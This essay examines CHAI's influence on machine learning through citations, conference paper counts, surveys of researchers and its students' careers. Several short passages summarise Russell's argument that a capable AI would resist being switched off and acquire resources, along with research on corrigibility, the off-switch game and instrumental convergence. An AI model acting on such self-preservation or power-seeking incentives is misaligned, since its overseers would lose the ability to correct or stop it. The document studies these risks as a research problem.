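| Alignment foundations | Alignment Forum | Stuart Armstrong (154), Scott Garrabrant (95), Abram Demski (94), John Wentworth (57) |
| Value alignment | Alignment Forum | Stuart Armstrong (54), Steven Byrnes (32), Paul Christiano (29), Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah (25 each) |

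Three of CHAI's founding investigators rank near the top of the first group, which covers systems that act in an environment and usually learn by reinforcement. Levine, who ranks first, is a Berkeley professor known for robot learning, so the group probably includes a lot of research that its authors would not have called alignment.

The value alignment group is more surprising. It covers how to work out what people want and stop AI systems from acting against it, which is close to CHAI's own programme, yet most of it appeared on the forum. Shah is the only CHAI name among its five leading authors. This may be because the groups were based on wording rather than citations or affiliation. A CHAI paper on human preferences written in the language of reinforcement learning would tend to be grouped with other reinforcement learning papers.

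### What arXiv adds without a conference

Google Scholar indexes arXiv, so an author who turns a post into an arXiv paper can gather citations without submitting to a conference. By 2022 some forum users were urging others to do this with their best work. They expected it to bring readers from outside the alignment community, and they pointed out that an author submitting to a machine learning conference would rather cite a paper than a post. One research consultant who prepared evidence summaries for industry and government almost always had to leave out anything that the usual databases had not indexed.

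Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, wrote a post describing the different ways in which a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it (known as Goodhart's law). David Manheim persuaded him to make it a paper, and they put an expanded version with much the same ideas on arXiv without submitting it to a journal. The paper had no referee's approval, but it got seven citations in its first year and about 50 more by August 2022. Nobody knows how many citations the post would have attracted if Google Scholar had counted them.

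Manheim, Garrabrant and their helpers spent about a hundred hours turning the post into a paper. Another writer logged 89 hours converting a post that had taken perhaps 20 to write. Some of that time went into improving figures and references, and some into fixing page margins.

ArXiv rejects some submissions. Its moderators check that a submission looks like research but don't review it as a referee would. In 2022 they turned down Neel Nanda's analysis of how a small neural network learns arithmetic, first as a web page saved to PDF and then after he had it typeset as a paper. Others in the field considered it solid work and suspected that the formatting had counted against the first version. The moderators gave no reason for rejecting the second.

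Almost every CHAI paper was both posted on arXiv and presented at a conference, so it is difficult to say which led to its citations. ArXiv made the paper easy to find and respectable to cite. The conference added the referees' approval, a place on the programme and a line on the authors' CVs. CIRL was public for about six months before the NIPS meeting, and citations from that period were not responses to the talk or the poster.

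"Concrete Problems" and "Risks from Learned Optimization" appeared on arXiv but not at a conference, and both became standard references. They are weak evidence that CHAI could have had many of its citations by posting its papers only on arXiv. Both are exceptional, and people who choose examples from memory forget the arXiv papers that nobody read. A fairer test would compare papers that referees narrowly accepted with papers they narrowly rejected. Most papers in both groups are on arXiv, and the groups should be similar in quality, so a difference in later citations would be mainly due to the conference.

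Such a test would still leave out one benefit CHAI got from submitting papers, since authors write differently when they expect referees. Chan's bandit paper got its main theorem because ICML's referees had asked for one, and later readers would have benefited from the theorem even if they found the paper on arXiv.

### Totals for each organisation

Riedel and Deibel also added up citations by organisation, which is the closest thing in the databases to a direct comparison of CHAI and MIRI. They tried to find every paper, report or book that 17 organisations with an interest in AI safety produced between 2016 and 2020, excluding blog posts, and found about 360. They divided each item's citations equally among the organisations behind it, so a paper with 100 citations that listed both CHAI and OpenAI would give each 50.

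CHAI was one of the four largest producers of technical safety research in the database, along with OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Citation totals differed so much that the compilers had to redraw their chart on a smaller scale to make some organisations visible. They warned against reading much into the differences, because they thought citations measure how much people discuss a paper, which is a poor guide to its importance, much as the biggest topics on Twitter are seldom the most important.

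The comparison with MIRI is also flawed because MIRI had largely stopped publishing. By 2020 it kept its research private by default. Apart from some blog posts, its only items for that year were papers it had released as preprints several years before. Riedel and Deibel give the example of "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper that was available by 2017 and formally published in 2020. A low citation total for MIRI would partly reflect how little it published, so it couldn't show what would have happened to CHAI's papers if they had been posted on a forum.

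The totals also depended on which papers Riedel and Deibel chose to include. They wanted research motivated by concerns about transformative AI, and they accepted papers that left the concern out "for appearance reasons", which would cover a paper like "Inverse Reward Design". They therefore had to guess at motives, which was easier when the first page named a safety organisation.

Dan Hendrycks's research on image classifiers shows how this could go wrong. The database included AugMix, a method he developed with DeepMind co-authors to make classifiers more robust. It left out his paper from the same year on how well classifiers work on blurred and noisy images, which had no DeepMind co-author and about four times as many citations. That paper would have had by far the most citations on the 2019 list. The compilers added it after another researcher complained, but said they might remove it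 because they thought someone would have written it without any concern about transformative AI. They admitted that many of the DeepMind papers they had included might fail the same test, and their critic thought the same of most of the CHAI papers.

### From nine safety papers to 999

CHAI's stated aim was for other people to take up alignment, so papers by outsiders matter more to its case than the number of its own. There are now many more of them. A 2026 count used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 by title and abstract. It found nine AI safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, even though NeurIPS had not yet met that year. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 to 8.3 per cent. The total number of accepted papers grew only about fourfold, so most of the increase came from the larger share.

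The count also covered links to dedicated safety organisations, training programmes and funders, which involved reading the full text of the papers. The full text could be retrieved for 954 of the 999 papers for 2026.

| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers with full text | 9 | 954 |
| Linked to a tracked safety organisation or funder | 5 | 150 |
| No link found | 4 | 804 |
| Share with a link | 56% | 16% |

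The organisations greatly increased their output, but the number of papers from everyone else rose from 4 to 804. The search missed perhaps one link in ten, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 share to only about 17 per cent.

Counts of safety papers vary widely depending on what they include. Riedel and Deibel found 92 technical papers on transformative AI for 2019, including work from journals and smaller conferences as well as unreviewed manuscripts. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, used a very broad definition and counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2 per cent of all AI research. The number per year roughly quadrupled over that period.

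ETO also found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. The difference may reflect the subject's legitimacy, but it could also come from a few very popular papers, or from the leading producers, Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, whose papers attract attention on any topic. The figure covers every kind of venue, so it can't show whether publishing at a conference helped.

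Apparent falls in output can be as misleading as averages. Riedel and Deibel counted 73 technical papers from safety organisations in 2019 but only 50 in 2020, and they couldn't explain the drop. Kirchner and colleagues found a steep drop on arXiv after 2019 while the Alignment Forum kept growing, which could have meant that researchers were writing posts instead of papers. They suspected that their collection was incomplete, so they trained a classifier to find more alignment papers in arXiv's AI section. With those papers included, arXiv was growing as fast as the forum.

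The conference count may leave out safety papers that are described as something else, because the classifier uses only titles and abstracts. This matters particularly for CHAI. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors, for example, presented IRD as a way for robots to cope with new terrain. If authors avoided the word "safety" in 2019 but put it in their titles in 2026, some of the increase would come from the change in wording, and the amount of research would have grown by less than the count suggests. That change would still be a gain in legitimacy, since authors wouldn't put the word in a title if the subject embarrassed them.

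### Separate circles at the same conferences

Researchers can publish at the same conferences and still have little to do with one another. Roytburg and Miller examined this for AI safety and AI ethics, the neighbouring field that deals with harms such as biased or unaccountable systems. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety, ethics or both from 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these 6,442, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and only 609 about both.

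They then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of these links, 83.1 per cent connected two people in the same field. Among links involving safety researchers the figure was 73.5 per cent, and among those involving ethics researchers it was 68.2 per cent. Both are lower than the overall figure because each link between the fields counts in both groups but only once in the total. For every 100 links between the fields, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics.

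Five per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of links that stayed within one field rose to 89.7 per cent.

The divide may be less severe than these figures suggest. Just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had published work that matched keywords from both fields, so many people on one side have some experience of the other. The study also compares safety with ethics, not with machine learning as a whole, so it can't show whether alignment researchers write papers with people in areas such as robotics or computer vision, which would be closer to what CHAI hoped for. It does show that a place in the main programme is not enough to bring two groups together, even when both worry about the effects of AI.

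### Whether CHAI can take the credit

The 804 papers without a link to a safety organisation are what CHAI said it wanted. If nearly all the 2026 papers had come from a few charities and their grantees, CHAI's strategy would look like a failure.

The timing fits less well. By 2019, CHAI had been sending papers to these conferences for three years, and CIRL and IRD had both appeared at NIPS, but safety papers were still 0.3 per cent of the programme. The share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT had made language models famous and given thousands of researchers a system whose misbehaviour they could study. CHAI had stayed about the same size, so it is unlikely to have caused a sudden jump in its eighth year.

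The growth in safety papers came mainly in subjects other than those CHAI had promoted. Across all years, the largest category was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Alignment training followed with 457, then adversarial robustness with 298 and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) with 286. Assistance games have no separate category. Some of CHAI's ideas may fall under alignment training, which includes learning from human feedback, but OpenAI and DeepMind had their own paper on that at NIPS 2017. Agent foundations, MIRI's kind of research, had only 27 papers.

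Many of the papers came from organisations other than CHAI. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, led 48, the Montreal institute Mila led 46 and Google DeepMind led 42. DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Open Philanthropy, CHAI's main funder, is acknowledged in 120 papers, twelve times as many as the next philanthropic funder. It also funded many other groups, and its support would probably have produced some growth at the conferences even if CHAI had not existed.

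CHAI's earlier work could still have made the growth easier. A doctoral student who wanted to write about reward hacking in 2023 could point to an IRD paper with an oral presentation at NIPS, which a sceptical supervisor might have found more persuasive than a forum post. But the same student could also have pointed to "Concrete Problems", which carried Google's name and was not published at a conference.

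## What surveys and interviews of machine learning researchers show

Most people who publish at NeurIPS and ICML never write about alignment, so paper and citation counts reveal little about their views on it. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors four times since 2016. The surveys include a set of questions on what respondents think of an argument by Stuart Russell, which makes the results unusually relevant to CHAI.

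### Russell's argument as a survey question

The survey shows respondents a short passage in which Russell explains why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. He is worried about machines that are very good at making decisions, not about "spooky emergent consciousness". The function such a machine maximises may not match human values, which are hard to pin down. And any sufficiently capable machine will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it do its job.

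Russell also gives a mathematical reason to expect that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". If a system optimises over n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. This is why the table-clearing robot put the plates in the bin.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) includes these three questions. The main one is "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?", with five answers from "not a real problem" to "among the most important problems in the field". The other two are about how valuable it is to work on the problem today, and how hard the problem is, compared with other problems in AI.

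Russell wrote the passage in 2014, two years before CHAI opened, for Edge.org, a website where scientists publish short essays. The surveys therefore measure how conference authors react to an argument from a website, and they don't include any mention of CIRL, inverse reward design or the off-switch game.

### Most of the change came before ChatGPT

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, which went to researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences. The survey closed in June 2016, two months before Berkeley announced CHAI, so it is a good baseline. AI Impacts finished the second survey in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the third, from October 2023, which also invited researchers who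 had published at ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI or in a leading journal.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio covered it in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which includes the answers on safety research in general but none on Russell's argument.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 2,052 |
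| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important | 39% | 58% | 54% | not reported |
| It is harder than other AI problems | 33% | 57% | 57% | not reported |
| Society should give safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% | 72% |

The share of respondents who rated Russell's problem in the top two categories rose by 19 percentage points before ChatGPT and fell by four afterwards. The fall may be due to chance, because AI Impacts gives most questions to a random subset of respondents, and the margin of error would be about four points even if everyone had answered this one. The share who chose the top category rose from 5 per cent to 21 and then fell to 13, and that fall is less likely to be chance.

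The 2016 paper labels the second-highest answer "important", while the later surveys label it "very important". If respondents in 2016 saw "important", that answer was easier to choose, and the true increase was larger than the table shows.

Support for safety research followed the same pattern, rising 20 points by 2022 and only three more by the end of 2024. Some of that rise may have come by 2019, when Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from the top machine learning conferences. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that a strong majority of them thought safety research should be a priority. However, AI Impacts warns that the 2019 survey reworded many questions, so it can't be used to date the change precisely.

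Researchers' opinions therefore changed well before their output did, since safety's share of conference papers grew fastest after ChatGPT. Their answers about the value of working on the problem may explain the delay. In 2022, 58 per cent rated the problem very important or higher, but only 27 per cent thought it more valuable to work on than other AI problems, and 40 per cent thought it less valuable. In 2016, 8 per cent had thought it more valuable and 63 per cent less valuable. In 2023 respondents still did not generally consider it a better use of their time than other problems.

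### Who replied

Most of the researchers AI Impacts invited did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI risk. If people who considered Russell's problem very important were twice as likely as everyone else to take part, the true share in 2023 would be 37 per cent rather than 54. The same bias would lower the shares in the earlier surveys from 39 per cent to 24 and from 58 per cent to 41, which still leaves a rise of 17 points between them. The trend is therefore more reliable than the level in any one year, provided that the bias stayed about the same as response rates fell.

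Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, argues in her *FAQ* on their methods that a large bias is unlikely. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid people to take part. Ninety-five per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have left because they objected to the questions about extinction. Grace concedes that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to respond, and that some recipients may have recognised the organisers' ties to that community.

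Such people seem to have been a small part of the sample. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. If all of them rated Russell's problem in the top two categories, removing them would lower the total from 54 to about 49 per cent. The equivalent group made up 8 per cent of respondents in 2016, so its growth can't explain much of the rise.

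A different imbalance matters more for CHAI, which wanted to reach senior researchers and researchers at the leading AI companies. In 2016 Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of people who hadn't replied, and the respondents were somewhat more junior. They averaged 8.6 years in the field and about 2,700 citations, against 11.1 years and 4,500 citations for the others. Senior researchers sit on hiring committees and tell students which topics are worth pursuing. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

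### What respondents agreed to

Survey respondents learn that the argument is Russell's before they read it. Many will have learned AI from his textbook, so some of their approval may have been for him rather than the argument. AI Impacts could have tested this by giving half the respondents the same passage without his name, but the 2022 questionnaire has only the version that names him.

The passage also combines several claims. A roboticist who has watched a machine exploit a badly written reward function might call the problem very important without believing that AI will ever seek resources or resist being switched off. The two NIPS papers by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had also let readers take the problem seriously without holding that belief.

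Other answers from 2023 suggest that many respondents distinguished Russell's argument from the usual discussion of AI risk. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven per cent answered "almost entirely" and 44 per cent "to a large extent". About half the sample therefore thought such concerns were mostly confused, and about half thought Russell had identified a very important problem. The groups asked these two questions overlapped only partly, if at all, but some people must have held both opinions or come close to it. This is roughly what CHAI would hope for if a technical presentation by a respected researcher makes the subject easier to accept.

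Researchers also ranked some other worries higher. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent thought AI's ability to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. Grace criticises what appears to be the same survey for its 4 per cent response rate. The results are compatible in any case, because someone can think a problem very important without putting it first.

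### Why opinion may have changed

Researchers did come to expect human-level AI sooner, but too late to explain the rise. The surveys asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which respondents gave this an even chance moved only from 2061 to 2060. It moved to 2047 in 2023, when the rating of Russell's problem did not rise.

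The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the typical respondent did not become more pessimistic. The average rose from 9 to 14 per cent by 2022 before returning to 9, so a minority may have become more alarmed for a time. But many of those who changed their rating of the problem must have done so without thinking disaster much more likely. They seem to have become more willing to call alignment a proper problem for the field, which is close to what CHAI meant by legitimacy.

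It is also possible that hardly anyone changed their mind. The conferences grew quickly between the first two surveys, and newcomers may have held different opinions from the people already there. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted its earlier respondents again to compare their answers over time. That comparison could help distinguish changes of opinion from changes in who attended, but AI Impacts' account of the main 2022 survey doesn't include its results.

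CHAI may have had nothing to do with either persuasion or turnover. In the six years between the surveys, "Concrete Problems" also came out, OpenAI and DeepMind published safety research, Russell published a book for general readers, and there was a great deal of press coverage. A survey could begin to separate these influences by asking respondents where they first encountered the argument and whether they had read any of CHAI's papers. But people who already cared about alignment would be more likely to have read them, so a difference between readers and non-readers wouldn't prove that the papers had persuaded anyone.

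CHAI also started from a stronger position than its talk of a cloistered safety community implies. In 2016, before CHAI existed, 70 per cent of respondents already thought Russell's problem was at least moderately important, so CHAI's papers can't have created that acceptance. By 2022 the figure was 82 per cent, and few people still dismissed the problem outright.

### Objections in conversation

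Multiple-choice answers don't show why a researcher accepts or rejects an argument. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about risks from advanced AI and put the main arguments to them one at a time, including the alignment problem and the claim that a capable system would have reasons to protect itself and gain power.

The researchers were divided on whether such incentives would arise. The most common objection was that designers would not write an objective that produced them. Others expected people or other machines to supervise the system and step in. "Corrigibility" and "The Off-Switch Game" describe how specialists had found it very difficult to write an objective that avoids these incentives, even in tiny models. The objections suggest that the technical work had not reached many of the people CHAI hoped to influence, or had not convinced them.

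Seventeen interviewees were more concerned about people misusing AI, and 11 thought humanity faced other, more dangerous large-scale risks. Of the 55 who discussed whether they might work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested.

When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51 per cent reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. These were self-reports with no comparison group, so the real effect may have been smaller. The figure is still high for a single conversation, and talking to researchers may be an easier way to reach them than writing a conference paper. CHAI's shared workspace gave its students many chances to have such conversations.

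### A term that most experts had not heard

Researchers may also know an idea without knowing what alignment specialists call it. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. The term spread mainly through books, websites and forums rather than conference papers.

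Russell explains the same idea in one sentence of his passage, without naming it. In 2022 and 2023, more than half of the conference authors rated the problem he described very important or higher. Field's result is therefore evidence that the forums' vocabulary had not spread far, but not that experts would reject the idea if someone explained it to them. The result would be more useful alongside a figure for familiarity with "assistance game", a term CHAI did promote at conferences. Without that comparison, the low figure for "instrumental convergence" may only mean that most AI researchers know little jargon from outside their own specialism.

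Field found that the experts fell into two broad groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Some written answers show how far the first group's concerns were from the debate between CHAI and MIRI. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert replied that the most pressing danger was companies using AI unethically, and another replied that current methods would not lead to general AI.

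### Which introductions researchers preferred

Gates and Collin Burns came closest to comparing academic and forum writing directly. They gave introductory readings on AI safety to randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2021, and asked how much they liked and agreed with each one. Between 28 and 30 people rated each reading.

The researchers preferred readings aimed at a machine learning audience, which were mostly by machine learning researchers and were more technical and less philosophical than the others. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* singles out "More Is Different", a series of posts by the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt, as one of the more popular choices. Gates's own material also did well, while readings by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy whose essays were widely read on the forums, did badly.

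The samples were too small for the exact ranking of the readings to mean much. The readings also differed in several ways, so a preference for Steinhardt over Cotra could come from his subject, style or profession. Length may have affected the ratings too. One commenter doubted that many participants would spend over an hour on a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and a low rating from someone who had skimmed it would not be a fair judgment of its argument. Gates and Burns had mostly chosen short pieces written for machine learning researchers, so the readings were not a balanced sample of forum writing.

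The general preference is still good news for CHAI, whose papers used the kind of technical language that participants seem to have liked most. But conference authors liked Steinhardt's series even though it was a set of blog posts, neither peer reviewed nor published in any proceedings. If they responded to technical language and to an author from their own field, CHAI could have offered both on a website.

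Some forum readers thought Steinhardt was popular because his posts gave sceptics less to reject. The posts barely mention alignment and don't explicitly claim that AI could threaten human existence. One reader worried that recruiting people with whichever arguments they found most agreeable would attract researchers who had never understood the problem, a concern that also applies to "Inverse Reward Design".

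## Where CHAI's students came from and where they went

Spending five or six years on a doctorate at CHAI is a much bigger commitment than rating Russell's problem "very important" in a survey, and CHAI has had few enough of these students to look at them individually. If CHAI's papers recruited people to alignment, some of its students should have come because of a paper. Alternatively, the students may have arrived already interested in alignment and used the papers to learn how to do the research.

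### Applicants, places and invitations

CHAI's evidence that it attracted students comes mainly from its 2020 report, in which Russell wrote that BAIR's admissions committee was increasingly seeing applicants mention CHAI in their statements. Six new doctoral students joined that autumn, a record for the centre, out of a total of about 25. Attendance at the annual workshop rose from 30 in 2017 to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020.

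CHAI collected all of these figures itself and gave none for applicants. Applicants usually name the groups they hope to join. Because interest in AI was growing everywhere in those years, the share of applicants who named CHAI would be better evidence than the number who did.

Workshop attendance partly reflects how many people the organisers chose to invite. CHAI chose participants whom earlier participants had recommended, and attendance rose most in 2020, when the event moved online. A little over half of that year's participants reported making significant changes to their work because of the workshop. This may overstate the workshop's effect, because CHAI had mostly invited people who were already strongly interested in reducing the risks of advanced AI.

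Later reports suggest that the growth levelled off. In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) counted eight new graduate students between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. That period includes autumn 2020, so the eight presumably include the six he had already announced. The 2021 workshop, also online, drew just over 150 people, about the same as the year before. In the 2023 report, Russell counted only two new graduate students in twelve months.

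The people page provides a rough check, because CHAI gives a starting date for each of the 20 doctoral students it listed in September 2026:

| Began in autumn | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students still listed | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The earlier cohorts were larger than the page shows, since some of those students have finished. But hardly anyone who began in 2023 or later will have left, so the fall from six new students in 2020 to about two a year seems real, unless CHAI has been slow to add newcomers to the page. The report counted two students who began in 2022, but the page lists four. The page names Russell as the adviser of two of them, so the report may have counted only his students.

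Professors can supervise only so many students, so a smaller intake doesn't mean that fewer people wanted to come.

### How the first students arrived

CHAI's papers can't have brought most of its early students to Berkeley. People normally apply to American doctoral programmes in the winter before they start, and the CIRL paper became public only in June 2016. CHAI gives starting dates for nine of the 13 graduates in the table below, and six of those nine had begun by autumn 2016. A paper could still have changed what they worked on after they arrived, but the little that CHAI records about them mostly suggests other causes.

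Dylan Hadfield-Menell came to Berkeley in 2013 after a master's at MIT, and his research turned towards AI safety while he was a student. He was the first author of the CIRL paper, so he helped start the literature that might have recruited later students. His supervisors, who included Russell, are more likely to have influenced his turn to safety than any conference paper.

Jaime Fisac also started in 2013 and worked on how robots can avoid collisions. In spring 2016 Russell and Dragan taught a graduate course called Human-Compatible AI, several months before the centre opened. Russell traces Fisac's interest in CHAI to that course. Fisac then became a regular at the centre's seminar and co-wrote the 2018 paper that made CIRL games easier to solve.

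Russell also credits CHAI's courses with attracting the interest of Smitha Milli, who began a doctorate in 2017. The other two courses he lists ran in 2018 and 2020, so Milli almost certainly took the first. A course can reach students who have already chosen Berkeley for other reasons, and it gives them a whole term to consider an argument that had to fit into the introduction of a NIPS paper.

Rohin Shah spent his first years at Berkeley on program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a description of what the program should do. According to CHAI, he joined the centre in his fourth year, after he became convinced that building safe, aligned AI was important. CHAI doesn't say what convinced him. He could have read the CIRL and off-switch papers by autumn 2017, but the order of events suggests he made up his mind before looking for a place to do the work.

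Daniel Filan had worked on AI safety before he published with CHAI. In 2016 he and three colleagues, including the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, studied whether an advanced AI would rewrite its own code to give itself easier goals. They found that it will leave its goals alone if and only if it anticipates the consequences of changing them and judges those consequences by its current goals. CHAI's page mentions his interest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good and has long treated AI risk as one of its main causes.

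Steven Wang, a research engineer at CHAI from 2018 to 2021, is the clearest example of someone recruited by something he read. He became interested in AI safety through the career guide of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people who want their careers to have a large social impact. Before becoming a research engineer, he was an intern at CHAI and worked with Hadfield-Menell on extending inverse reward design, a method from a CHAI paper.

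None of these accounts mentions a conference paper as a reason anyone joined. But CHAI wrote them, usually in a sentence or two, and a staff biography needn't mention what its subject read. The accounts also leave out people outside CHAI whom the papers may have reached. As a student, for example, Hadfield-Menell advised graduate students at other universities who wanted to work on AI safety, and some may have found him through his papers.

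### A summer's work on a CHAI paper

Many people first came to CHAI as interns. Lawrence Chan began his bandit paper as an intern and returned as a doctoral student. At least four of the 20 current doctoral students also started as interns.

Several interns had already been active in effective altruism or AI safety when they arrived. At least five mention effective altruism in their biographies, and two of them had helped run local groups. Others had started student societies on AI safety, including at Oxford and Lausanne. Neel Nanda had worked with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at DeepMind in the year before he came to CHAI. Most of the biographies describe only technical interests, so they don't show that the typical intern came through effective altruism.

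CHAI also looked for people in these circles, and found some of its recruits in the same places as MIRI. The 2020 report describes students and staff who served as "ambassadors" to people interested in AI safety at Effective Altruism Global conferences, and to those who had attended MIRI's AIRCS workshops, which introduced computer scientists to AI risk. Adam Gleave volunteered with 80,000 Hours as a doctoral student.

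The papers were also useful to people after they arrived at CHAI. Beth Barnes, in the first group of interns in 2017, implemented algorithms for IRL and inverse reward design and proved some of their properties. Charlie Griffin tried to adapt CIRL to ethical systems based on rules, and Lukas Berglund worked on a benchmark for assistance games. Andrew Garber's task was to extend CIRL to cases where the AI sees more than the human, and he became first author on the paper about the partially observable off-switch game.

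A precise model with a list of simplifying assumptions suits this kind of training because an intern can spend a summer dropping one assumption and seeing what changes. An open-ended essay about AI risk would be harder for a supervisor to divide into projects like this. But an equally precise model on a website could have served the same purpose as one in a conference paper, and Garber's paper also built on MIRI's formulation of the shutdown problem.

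CHAI's students also had two weekly seminars, one technical and one interdisciplinary, and could help teach the graduate courses. According to CHAI, its students said that informal, in-person contact mattered even more to their training, including time with other BAIR students and arguments with people who disagreed with them.

### Thirteen graduates

CHAI counts as students some people from allied laboratories whose only connection with the centre was a collaboration or a shared interest. The table includes only former Berkeley doctoral students whom CHAI names as its own and who either had Russell as an adviser or co-wrote a paper that the 2020 report lists among the centre's main outputs.

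| Now works in | Name | Doctorate | Research as a student | Post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | Machines uncertain about their objective | Associate professor, MIT |
| University | Jaime Fisac | 2013–2018 | Robots that are safe around people | Assistant professor, Princeton |
| University | Andrea Bajcsy | Finished 2022–23 | Robots that learn from physical corrections | Professor, Carnegie Mellon (2023) |
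| AI company | Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Inferring preferences from the state of the world | Safety team, Google DeepMind |
| AI company | Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | Learning among several agents | Researcher, Google DeepMind |
| AI company | Scott Emmons | No dates given | Theory and practice of alignment | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| AI company | Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | Agents that infer their owners' preferences | Model safety team, OpenAI |
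| AI company | Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | Learning objectives from people | Research scientist, Meta |
| Safety non-profit | Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | Specifying and comparing rewards | Founder, FAR AI |
| Safety non-profit | Vael Gates | 2016–2021 | Models of how people understand one another | Head of community, FAR AI |
| Safety non-profit | Lawrence Chan | 2023 (only date given) | Human values and interpretability | Technical staff, METR |
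| Safety non-profit | Daniel Filan | No dates given | How trained models work inside | Research manager, MATS |
| Other | Thanard Kurutach | 2016–2020 | Learning and planning for robots | Research scientist, Cruise |

FAR AI carries out safety research, and METR tests what AI models can do. Most of the table's entries come from CHAI's people page as of September 2026, which is out of date in places. It still lists Hadfield-Menell as an assistant professor, but his own website, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, gives his rank as associate professor. Kurutach's entry must be old too, since General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024. Some of the doctoral dates are a year earlier than in CHAI's other records. Micah Carroll, who began in 2020, is not in the table because the page still lists him as a current student, though that may also be out of date.

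The narrower rule leaves out five people whom CHAI counts. Dorsa Sadigh, now at Stanford, belonged to another Berkeley laboratory and was connected to CHAI through work with Dragan. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published mostly with two professors whom CHAI lists as affiliates. Olivia Watkins is at OpenAI, Thomas Krendl Gilbert runs a company called Hortus AI, and Paria Rashidinejad stayed at Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher.

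Adding them hardly changes the overall pattern:

| | University faculty | AI companies | Safety non-profits | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule (13 people) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| With the five others (18 people) | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

But including them would give CHAI credit for careers it influenced much less. Sadigh began her doctorate in 2012, four years before the centre opened, and Berkeley's robotics research influenced her at least as much as CHAI did. CHAI's own totals also need checking. The 2022 report mentions six students who had completed doctorates, but one of them, Karthika Mohan, was a postdoctoral researcher who already had a doctorate from UCLA.

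At least seven of the 13 have jobs that are explicitly about alignment or AI safety: the four at non-profits, plus Hadfield-Menell, Shah and Toyer. Emmons probably does too. Five of the 13 went to AI companies, which also fits CHAI's goal of getting the people who build AI to take up its ideas. But Berkeley's AI graduates get plenty of offers from such companies whatever they studied, so those jobs alone are weak evidence that the companies wanted alignment research.

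How much CHAI changed each person's career depends on what they came to do. Hadfield-Menell and Fisac came to Berkeley to do something else and later turned to alignment. Without CHAI, they would plausibly have stayed in conventional robotics. Filan would probably have worked on AI safety elsewhere.

### Several years or a few months

The nine graduates with two dates in the table took an average of a little over five and a half years to complete their doctorates. A programme like MATS places people with a mentor for a few months. If each placement lasted three months, more than 20 could run back to back in the time one doctorate takes. MIRI's AIRCS workshops were shorter still, and introduced people to the subject without trying to make them researchers.

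Short programmes such as MATS can also lead to mainstream publications. MATS has led more safety papers at the three big machine learning conferences than Google DeepMind. People can enter the field without a doctorate and still publish where CHAI does, so CHAI's choice of venue did not depend on being part of a university.

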